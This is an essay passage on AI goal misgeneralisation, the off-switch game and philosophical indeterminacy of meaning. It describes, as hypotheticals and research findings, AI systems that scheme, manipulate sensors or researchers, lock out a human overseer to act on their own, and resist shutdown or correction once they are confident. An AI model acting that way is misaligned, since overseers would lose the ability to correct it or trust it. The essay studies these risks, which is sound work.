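A goal can also become unsettled after training, as the system learns more about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of its ontology, its model of what exists and what states things can be in. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what the goal now requires.

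De Blanc works through a simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a function φ that matches each place in the new model with places in the old one, using probabilities where the match is unclear. If U is the old goal, the new goal is U∘φ, which gives each new place the average value of the old places it matches. A second function matches old places with new ones. A computer search adjusts both functions so that each model can replace the other as accurately as possible when predicting where a move leads and what the agent will see.

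In the best of ten runs, the new ends of the corridor matched the old ends, so the agent still goes to the right end, as its programmers would hope. The match was less neat in the middle, where the new second place matched the old second, the new fourth matched the old third, and the new third was split about evenly between the old second and third.

Suppose the programmers had wanted the agent to stand in the third place from the left. With the same φ, the translated goal would give a value of 1 to the fourth place and only about 0.5 to the third. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the second from the right. The programmers had no reason to say which description mattered, but under the translated goal it is effectively "second from the right".

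De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, which does not change with the model. But then the agent might manipulate the sensor signal instead of changing the world.

This gives sceptics some support, because de Blanc says that an agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan toward its goal. An agent that cannot resolve it might do nothing. But an agent with a general procedure for resolving it will resume planning, as skilfully as before, toward whatever goal the procedure produces.

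When an AI system is supposed to serve people, the translation problem arises from the start, because people's goals are defined in terms of their model of the world and the system has its own. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly value things they infer, such as whether others are happy, rather than what they see and hear, such as whether others look happy. But the things they infer may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what a system should do for that person.

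If the system uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes and predicts badly, but a better model may not include the things the person cares about. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, if anything, corresponds to the things in a person's model, and to say what "corresponds" means.

Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines a system that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but people notice it only when the pictures include news coverage of mass graves. They rank those worlds low. The system infers that people want to avoid mass graves in the news, which fits every ranking it received, and so it favours worlds where the killing goes unreported.

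Cappelen and Dever worry about the opposite mismatch, where the system has concepts that people lack. Their example is a data-mining system that investigates why lifespans are falling in a community. It picks out a factor that no human word describes, which links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system.

Designers cannot simply give a rule against injuring people to a system with no concept of injury, but Cappelen and Dever do not think this means abandoning the rule. Designers could look for concepts in the system that are suitably related to injury and harm. They would check whether facts about human flourishing determine what a concept is about, and consider what role the difference between a flourishing life and a poor one plays in our own thinking. People could also try to learn the system's concepts from examples and start using them.

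Both suggestions are sensible, but neither removes the difficulty. A concept close to our concept of injury would match it in most familiar cases, while a safety rule may matter most in an unfamiliar one. People who learned a concept from the system's examples would be in the same position as the system during training, because several concepts would fit every example they had seen.

### Why experience corrects beliefs but not goals

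One reason a system might keep its skills while its goal goes wrong is that experience corrects false beliefs and bad plans but not goals. If the code-labelling system wrongly believes that a function returns a positive number, running the function will reveal the mistake. If it plans badly, it will fail and can learn from that. But if its goal is the engineer's approval rather than correctness, it succeeds when it passes code with a hidden bug and the engineer agrees, so nothing prompts it to change its goal.

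*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* describes the same asymmetry in terms of the loss, the error score that training is designed to reduce. General capabilities usually lower the loss, while alignment with what the developers want usually does not. Developers also never fully know what their training rewards, because labels contain errors and an agent may find strategies that nobody considered.

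Training can correct goals just as well as beliefs if developers include enough examples in which the wrong goal earns a low score, much as one blue empty in the north yard would have ruled out the grey rule. But somebody has to think of those examples. A false belief about the world, by contrast, can keep causing failures for as long as the system is in use, whether or not anyone thought to test for it.

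According to *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, optimists think a robust motive to be helpful or obedient can guide a system through many kinds of new situations. Pessimists question whether the system has that motive. Both could be right, because a good motive might extend well to new situations even if developers were unable to tell from training whether they had produced one.

### Does the number of possible goals matter?

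Some people try to estimate the danger by counting goals. They argue that only a few of the goals that fit the training are ones the designers wanted, so the system will probably end up with one of the others. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects this reasoning. It responds to a report by Joe Carlsmith, which used a version of the argument to suggest that training might produce schemers, systems that pretend to share people's aims while secretly pursuing their own.

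They apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible sums. The network trains on 992 of the problems. A function that fits all 992 could give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the remaining 99,999,008 problems, so the number of such functions has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get almost all of the new problems wrong, which suggests that the network will too, but in practice networks trained this way do learn to solve new problems.

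Belrose and Pope cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that did nearly perfectly on their training data but little better than chance on new data. Some of these were close to the network that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5% of the time on new data. Since bad solutions were within reach and training still found a good one, training does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

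Counting also requires a way to divide up the possibilities, and different ways give different answers. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle, the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. The share of possible goals that are dangerous depends in the same way on how we list the goals.

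This is a good objection to estimating probabilities by counting possible goals. Friedl and colleagues' proof does not rely on such a count, so the objection does not refute it. But it does cast doubt on their premise that training may produce any agent with a perfect score, because real training methods strongly favour some solutions over others. If developers knew that a method reliably favoured the intended goal, the premise would be false for that method, but at present they know only part of what their methods favour.

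Readers of Belrose and Pope replied that a sensible count would give simpler goals more weight. Such a count correctly predicts that networks learn addition, since addition is much simpler than nearly all of the alternatives. But the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one the designers intended. Against this, one reader noted that a proxy goal in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments disappeared when a small percentage of the training levels were changed, although countless stranger goals would also have fit the training.

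Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has an exact inner goal for training to get right or wrong. A frog snaps at flies, which in its surroundings are usually also small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there must be a fact about whether the frog is after flies or dots. Belrose and Pope think there is no such fact and that none is needed, because training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They accept semantic indeterminacy but deny that it is dangerous.

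Belrose and Pope have some evidence that behaviour in new situations is predictable. They cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training is an excellent guide to performance on test data, even when the test data look fairly different. But a system can perform well on average and still do terribly in a few rare situations. Belrose and Pope also acknowledge that nobody yet knows which patterns in the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones that matter here. They estimate that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less, but a system can pursue the wrong goal without deceiving anyone.

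*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives counting some weight, but less when the count has little to do with how training works. For example, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet legs are common among such animals because evolution favours them. We do not know how hard it would be to design a training process that favours harmless goals as reliably. Counting is therefore a reason to be unsure what a system will aim at, but not enough reason to expect the worst.

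### If capable learners share our concepts

A different reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that capable learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world contains patterns that help anyone predict it. Wentworth gives an early version of the idea while explaining the pointers problem. Even an alien with a radically different model of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that studying one tree reveals something about the others. The alien would probably find no comparable pattern for ghosts.

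The way children learn words provides some support for the hypothesis. They learn from far too few examples to rule out every odd meaning, so they probably already divide up the world in roughly the way adults do. But children and adults have similar brains, so this is better evidence about people than about machines.

If the hypothesis is true, goals would be much easier to translate. Capable systems would rarely have concepts as alien as those Cappelen and Dever describe. A better model of the world could also usually represent what mattered in the old one, as quantum physics can still describe temperature.

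The hypothesis helps much less with goal-environment ambiguity, because sharing our concepts does not determine which of them a system will aim at. For example, "the code is correct" and "the engineer will say that the code is correct" are both natural concepts, and a capable system would probably have both. Friedl and colleagues prove their result even though they assume from the start that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

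Shared concepts would still make failures easier to foresee. If people can put the rival goals into words, developers can list them and test for each. They could plant bugs that they know the engineer will miss and see how the system labels the code. If they added this code to the training set with the right labels, the ambiguity would disappear, because pleasing the engineer would no longer produce the same labels as being correct. They could not do this for a rival goal that nobody had thought of.

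## The case that treating a goal as an open question makes a system safer

Developers cannot test for a rival goal that nobody has thought of, but they might limit the damage by building a system that checks with people before it acts on a guess. The port agent never checks, because nothing inside it marks the solvent as a doubtful case. Training would not settle a different agent's goal either, but that agent could take this into account by giving a probability to each of several candidate goals and treating what people say and do as evidence about which one is right.

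Uncertainty about its goal is not enough to change how an agent behaves. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that cannot learn more about its goal behaves exactly as if its goal were the average of the candidates. To behave differently, it needs somebody to ask and a reason to ask rather than act.

### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the human, but it does not know the utility of the action it is considering. The robot moves first. It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, which amounts to disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

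Suppose the port agent is considering moving a row of grey containers. It thinks the move is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It also thinks the manager knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the manager allows the move if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

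The result is general. Let U be the utility of the action, and let E stand for an average weighted by the agent's probabilities. Then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, since an informed human always picks the larger of U and 0. The right side is the value of the best choice the agent can make alone. The larger of U and 0 is never below either of them, so its average cannot be below either average. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

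Even slight doubt is enough to make the agent wait. If it puts the chance of +10 at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. The advantage of waiting disappears only when the agent is certain.

### How reliable the human has to be

This argument assumes that the manager knows what is in the containers and decides on that basis. If the manager's decision had nothing to do with the contents, waiting for it would never beat the best choice the agent could make alone. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

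Human error matters most when the agent is confident. If the manager gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting in the first example is worth 6 − 14ε. The agent therefore waits as long as the manager is wrong less than about 43% of the time, and switches itself off if the error rate is higher. When the agent is 99% confident, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, and an error rate of 2% is enough to make it go ahead without asking.

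In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) finds a threshold of about 1.2% in a similar case, where an assistant is 90% sure that its owner would like an expensive hotel. Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. An agent that maximises expected utility and trusts its own reasoning will always accept free information, but it may hear "no" and book the hotel anyway. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may even refuse to hear the answer, because the answer could mislead it.

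Ignoring an unreliable human can be sensible, as the toddler example shows, but that depends on the probabilities the agent started with. Neth thinks these are probably as hard to get right as the goal itself. Designers could make the agent less sure of itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without uncertainty will not keep its off switch when the human is only partly rational. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows more steeply when the agent has more actions to choose from.

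Proofs that such an agent will obey a shutdown request depend on demanding conditions. The conditions in *Human Control* (2023) include the human never asking for an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knowing what the human has observed. The second condition would fail if a manager had a camera the agent could not see.

### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

The agent's uncertainty also has to cover the mistake its designers made. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People could resolve the AI's uncertainty about its goal, but that uncertainty covers only the colour.

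*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus, and the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

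The faulty robot is as uncertain about θ as the working one. But both of its figures are higher than the 1 it expects from the safe action and the 0 from shutting down, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, it takes an action that is actually worth −50. This lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from the rest of the game under any strategy.

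The human does better if the robot has to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The human can ask for the safe action and switch the robot off if it starts to take the other action. This policy has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. However, if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works, the faulty version will take it and the loss returns. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a robot that has a slight incentive to keep the module.

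Programming errors threaten any design, as a defender of the original approach can point out. But people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, and a switch that works only if the programmers specified the range of possible goals correctly is a poor safeguard against mistakes in that specification.

### A system that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources would change the agent's incentives. If the port agent could learn from the shipping records whether the company wants the row moved, it could lock the manager out, read the records and then decide. This is worth 6, the same as waiting for a manager who is always right. If the manager is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 4.6, so the agent does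 better by locking the manager out.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. People want to be able to tell a system to let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it does not. But the system can learn what they know by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown, so that it can finish learning and then act.

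Designers might try to make it impossible for the system to learn its goal by observing people. The system would then never have a reason to defer to people, and it would eventually act on the average of the candidate goals it could not tell apart.

One objection is that a system which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs an off switch. Arbital agrees that designers could let a system improve itself at any speed if they knew how to choose starting assumptions that reliably led to the right answer, but says that nobody knows how to do this. If the assumptions leave out the right answer, the system will finish learning with a wrong one and have an incentive to resist people who try to change the assumptions.

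So the objection applies only if the designers have made a mistake of the kind Carey describes, in which case an uncertain system can end up as hard to correct as one with a fixed goal. Under this approach, designers write down what people might want and what would count as evidence, instead of writing down what people do want. According to Arbital, this may well be a much simpler task. A system that has a great deal left to learn, and does not plan far ahead, might defer for long enough to be useful.

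### What "what these people want" refers to

Suppose the company gives its agent the goal of doing whatever the people at the port want. "The people" might mean the manager, the company's owners or everyone who lives near the solvent. "Want" might mean what they say, what they choose, or what they would choose after thinking it over. If training never separates these readings, it leaves them open, just as the first port left open whether to move grey containers or empty ones. An agent could be properly uncertain about which containers to move but wrongly certain about whose answer counts.

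Asking does not avoid this problem. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about a machine built to make paperclips. If it pursued this goal hard enough, it would end up making borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and we did not. If its makers told it to ask us whether each object was a paperclip and see if we said yes, it would find borderline cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". A system at the port might accept a "yes" from anyone who had picked up the manager's radio.

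An agent's model may also lack the distinction the agent needs to ask about. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot repeatedly watches a person choose the good action, predicts every choice perfectly according to its model, and then performs the bad one. It can't be uncertain about which of the two the person wants, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

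A further difficulty arises if what people want is semantically indeterminate. In the off-switch game, U has a value before anyone asks, and the human's decision reveals whether it is positive. But the manager may have no settled view about a new kind of cargo until asked, and the wording of the question could then decide the answer. Neth mentions a related worry, that an assistant might have an incentive to change its owner's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

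Carlsmith thinks a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular system will put on it. An AI that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour should run into fewer strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. This is a reasonable answer for systems of moderate ability, though it requires some idea of how much pressure a system will apply.

### Extending a concept as people would

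When people cannot answer, a system has to extend their concepts itself, which Carlsmith thinks of as philosophy. Philosophers take a concept that works well in familiar cases, propose a principle that explains those cases, and test it on unfamiliar ones, adjusting the principle or their intuitions until the two are consistent.

There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practices. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, a question people could answer in more than one way by extending the practices they already have. They may still care that the extension is one they would endorse on reflection, so Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. An AI needs both the ability to do human-like philosophy and the disposition to do it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability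 and regards the disposition as the main difficulty.

Manipulation is the most worrying case in the essay. A very capable AI could predict how a person would respond to almost anything it said, and our idea of where persuasion becomes manipulation is not precise enough for that. The AI might be unable to ask people whether something counts as manipulation, because the case is too complicated for them to follow or there is no time. Even if it could ask, it might know that one wording would get a yes and another a no, so choosing the wording might itself be manipulation.

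Carlsmith also argues that the problem has limits. People often get philosophical questions wrong, usually without disaster, and it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone. Developers could first build systems that avoid the obvious dangers, then use them to help with finer questions. Questions about manipulation may need answers sooner, because the AI systems helping with the research could already be manipulating the researchers. No experiment can show whether someone has extended an ethical concept correctly, so the disposition is hard to train and check.

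### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers have published guidance that bears on cases their instructions do not cover. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic chose this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

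In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. A chain of command sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

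Both documents expect a model to work out what people intend, but neither relies on the model's uncertainty to keep it under control. Anthropic asks its model to respect oversight because the model's values might be wrong, and OpenAI sets firm boundaries that developers and users cannot change. Both approaches are closer to Carey's separate shutdown module than to the off-switch game, although a written instruction to a trained model is much harder to verify than a small piece of code.

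Models also don't always behave as their guidance says they should. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026). A model told to use its judgment may also settle an open question whichever way helps it complete its task, as some did in the security tests of 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases.

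## Whether unsettled meaning makes behaviour unsettled

Developers guide AI systems with words, and some philosophers hold that nothing settles what words refer to. If these philosophers are right, an AI system's goal may have no settled meaning, however carefully people train or instruct the system. This might reassure a sceptic about AI risk or alarm somebody who fears unpredictable systems. Both reactions assume that unsettled meaning affects what the system does.

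### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she does not know. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". She guesses that the word means "rabbit", and checks by asking "Gavagai?" when other things are in view. The speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why this is not enough. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on its head, so every yes or no fits "undetached rabbit part" as well as it fits "rabbit". The translator might point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she also has to translate "is the same as", and if those words mean "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits both translations.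 Some philosophers have tried to devise a better question, and others think Quine could always adjust the translation to match the answer.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence for any scientific theory also fits rival theories, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that both translations would still fit even if we accepted one theory of the physical world as entirely true. The port agent's 64 rules differ from the translations because, if we knew everything about its circuits, we could tell which rule it follows.

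Donald Davidson drew a milder conclusion than Quine, comparing rival interpretations to different scales for measuring temperature. On either view, the translator expects the speaker to answer yes or no to the same questions whichever translation she picks. Her choice also makes no difference to what they catch if they hunt together.

### Three containers and a change of names

Hilary Putnam gave a more general argument, which also works for machines. Suppose the port agent tracks three containers, one red, one green and one blue, under the names A, B and C. The red one is empty and the others are full.

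The colours can be arranged in a fixed circle, with green after red, blue after green, and red after blue. On a swapped reading, each name refers to the next container round the circle. The predicates shift to match, so "empty" applies to any container that comes immediately after an empty one.

| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is empty | Red is empty | Green comes after an empty container | true |
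| B is empty | Green is empty | Blue comes after an empty container | false |
| C is empty | Blue is empty | Red comes after an empty container | false |
| A is on the barge | Red is on the barge | Green comes after a container that is on the barge | true once red is on the barge |

Every sentence keeps its truth value. Three containers allow six such schemes, counting the ordinary one, and ten containers would allow 3,628,800.

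Reinterpreting the agent's symbols doesn't change what it does, because the camera and the wiring stay the same. If its goal is "A is on the barge", it still sends a signal and the crane lifts the red container. The goal is also satisfied in the same circumstances under both readings, since both require the red container to be on the barge. So a goal can have settled content even when nothing settles what each word in it refers to.

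One objection is that A refers to the red container because the agent's camera and crane connect the two. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, and that one can reinterpret the word "cause" as easily as any other. The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a causal constraint on reference requires an interpretation to conform to the actual causes, which is more than making a sentence about causes come out true. In the port, A's reference would then depend on where the wire runs, whatever the word "wire" means. Lewis's argument seems stronger, but the crane lifts the red container whichever of them is right.

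*The Price of Inscrutability* extends the argument to interpretations on which words change their reference arbitrarily from moment to moment. It treats this as a serious drawback, because reasoning seems to depend on words keeping their reference. If "A" began referring to a different container halfway through an inference, the agent's conclusion might not follow from its premises. But its program would still carry the symbol from one step to the next and send the same signal to the crane.

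The point holds for semantic indeterminacy in general. If two readings both fit everything a system would do, they imply the same behaviour. They may still differ on whether the system has made a mistake, as with the magnetic bacteria, but a biologist can predict which way the bacteria will swim without settling that question.

Semantic indeterminacy therefore supports neither side by itself. It does not produce surprises, and it does not loosen a system's plans, so it cannot support the loose-plan version of the harmlessness argument. A system without cameras may lack settled reference and also steer badly, but it steers badly because it has no cameras. A system might also read Quine, decide that its goal has no settled meaning and change its plans, but its belief would cause that change, whether or not Quine was right.

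### When ambiguity is harmless

Researchers on reward learning, in which a program infers from data what it should aim for, make a similar distinction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that several reward functions, or ways of scoring outcomes, often fit even infinite data. For instance, two of them may produce the same expert behaviour, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. This ambiguity causes no trouble if all the reward functions that fit lead to the same outcome when used.

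*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a way to formalise this. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R produces, and g(R) the result of using R in some application. The data cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every such pair.

Doubling every reward and penalty changes none of the agent's choices, so ambiguity about their scale is harmless in any port. Ambiguity about whether empties or grey containers are rewarded is harmless only while the agent stays in the first port.

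### A rule that changes at 57

Saul Kripke's best-known example is an ambiguity of this more worrying kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

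On this hypothesis, you should have answered 5. All the sums you have ever done fit both functions.

Putnam's readings always predict the same behaviour, whereas plus and quus diverge once either number reaches 57. A calculator that computed quus would add smaller numbers correctly but give 5 for 68 + 57. If two accounts of an AI system's goal differ in this way, they predict different behaviour, and we cannot tell from a clean record which to expect.

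Kripke's question, however, was about meaning. His sceptic grants that you know everything about your mind and past behaviour, then asks which of these facts makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57. Kripke held that the relation between what people mean and what they do next is "normative, not descriptive". If you mean addition by "plus", you should say 125, but you might still get it wrong.

We can predict what someone will do without settling what they mean. In the encyclopedia's example, a person called Smith never carries and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. Smith may mean addition and keep making a mistake, or may be correctly following some other rule, but we should expect 28 either way. Kripke also describes a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anybody to add, so no behaviour could ever reveal the difference.

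The quus case can therefore illustrate two problems. The first is semantic indeterminacy, which arises when we know all of a system's dispositions and ask what it means. The answer makes no difference to what the system will do. The second is underdetermination, which arises when we try to predict the system's behaviour from its record alone, and that behaviour may surprise us.

Neural networks can depart abruptly from a good record. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that models trained on addition are nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they trained on but collapse on longer ones. They examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some by a lot, but the models still collapsed beyond it. Barman and colleagues conclude that passing more test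 cases only lengthens a finite record. They propose testing whether a model can turn a word problem into a general formula and then apply the formula to new numbers. This should be more informative, although Kripke's sceptic could raise the same objection to any finite set of such tests. The models also failed by losing a skill, whereas a system that computed quus would be skilfully following a rule nobody wanted.

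### Does this make alignment impossible?

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) summarises an argument, first published in *AI & Society* in 2024, that nobody can reliably align the behaviour of language models with human values. People can put a model in so many situations that tests cover only a tiny part of them, and the number of functions the model might have learned is effectively infinite. One such function is to tell people the truth. Another is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Everything researchers could observe before that date fits both functions, and the same problem arises with any later date. Arvan thinks that looking inside the network does not help, because that evidence also comes from a limited range of conditions.

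But the same reasoning applies to people. The record of a colleague who has been honest for thirty years also fits "honest until next Tuesday". Arvan accepts part of this comparison. He says we can get adequate behaviour from AI only as we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But deterrence also relies on past evidence. A burglar's record fits "afraid of prison until next Tuesday" as well as it fits "afraid of prison". If past evidence is good enough to justify a police force, then safety tests must provide some useful evidence too.

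A defender could say that we have better grounds for trusting people than models, because we share a biology with other people and have often seen how they behave when they gain power. Arvan notes that no language model has ever held power over humanity, and that models can know when they are being tested. These are good reasons to be more cautious about models than about colleagues. But they depend on facts that could change, whereas an impossibility proof is supposed to hold whatever researchers find out.

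Infinitely many rivals can also have a low total probability. Someone could give "tell the truth" a probability of 0.99, the first date-limited rival 0.005, the next 0.0025, and keep halving. The rivals would then have a combined probability of 0.01. These figures are invented, and the real risk of dishonesty may be far higher, but that does not follow from the number of rivals.

Arvan's argument therefore shows that finite tests leave some uncertainty, as all tests do. How much they leave depends on which rivals are plausible. "Tell the truth until midnight" is not very plausible, but "Tell the truth except when a lie would succeed" is more troubling because it is short, would suit any system with an aim to hide, and predicts good behaviour in every test the system recognises. Developers should worry about that rule even if it is the only rival.

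### Why some descriptions are better than others

If we have to judge which rivals are plausible, the content of a goal matters after all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can justifiably attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We predict a planet's path from physics and an alarm clock's ringing from its design. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we can better predict an advanced chess computer by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals.

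By this standard, "it moves grey containers" is a good description of the port agent under the grey rule, because it predicts that the agent will ignore the blue empties and fetch the solvent. A list of the containers the agent has moved so far fits the record just as well but predicts nothing. Dennett accepted that two descriptions may tie as the best, and thought that no further fact would settle which is true. Such a tie is as harmless as Putnam's swap if both descriptions make the same predictions.

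Finding a good description of a model can be hard. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can predict what a dog will do from its beliefs about unattended food, because we are fairly sure what dogs want. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two explain the same output. If a model only converses, we also have no separate actions to compare with its words. These difficulties limit what we can find out, but they do not show that all descriptions of a model are equally good.

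Lewis gave a reason to prefer some assignments of meaning even before comparing their predictions. Most collections of things are a jumble, such as the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and Lewis's left shoe. Others follow real similarities in nature, and Lewis argued that these are more eligible to be what a word means. Eligibility comes in degrees, so silver things are a more eligible class than metal things, metal things than green things, and green things than "grue" things, where "grue" means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. On this view, the right interpretation best balances choosing eligible meanings with making what people say true.

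This would rule out Putnam's wilder schemes but may not settle Quine's case. Although the encyclopedia presents rabbits as more eligible than undetached rabbit parts, Lewis wrote that the parts seem only a little less eligible, if at all.

"Tell the truth until midnight" resembles "grue", so on Lewis's proposal it is a poor candidate for the goal of a model that seems honest. But a theory of meaning cannot guarantee what the model will do after midnight. For that we need evidence about which patterns training favours, and experiments do suggest that networks learn some features more readily than others. Eligibility also does not count against the grey rule, since grey is about as natural a property as green. Lewis's proposal would narrow down the rival goals, but some of the most dangerous would remain.

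### Which kinds of indeterminacy can matter

Of the five kinds of indeterminacy, only the semantic kind does not by itself affect how dangerous an agent is. Underdetermination by training matters because it leaves open which agent the company will get. An observer's ignorance can lead a manager to set the agent to work beside the solvent, though it does not change the agent. Dispositions that vary with context matter directly because they can make a test misleading.

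When reference fails, as when an agent is sent to the missing Berth 12, the danger depends on what the agent does when its search fails. Two philosophers could agree on everything the agent does and still disagree about what "Berth 12" meant, but their disagreement has no effect on anyone's safety.

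## Whether skill survives when the goal goes wrong

The loose-plan version of the harmlessness argument predicts that an agent will lose skill in situations where its training did not settle which of several goals to pursue. Small agents that play simple video games are a good test of this, because researchers control exactly what information the agents get in training. Each agent is a neural network that receives a picture of the game and chooses a move. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network to make moves that lead to reward more likely.

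### A coin, a maze and some keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the founding experiments, first described in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). The best known uses the game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only reward. The team trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels so that it could not rely on a memorised route. The coin was always at the far right in these levels. After training, the team put it in random places.

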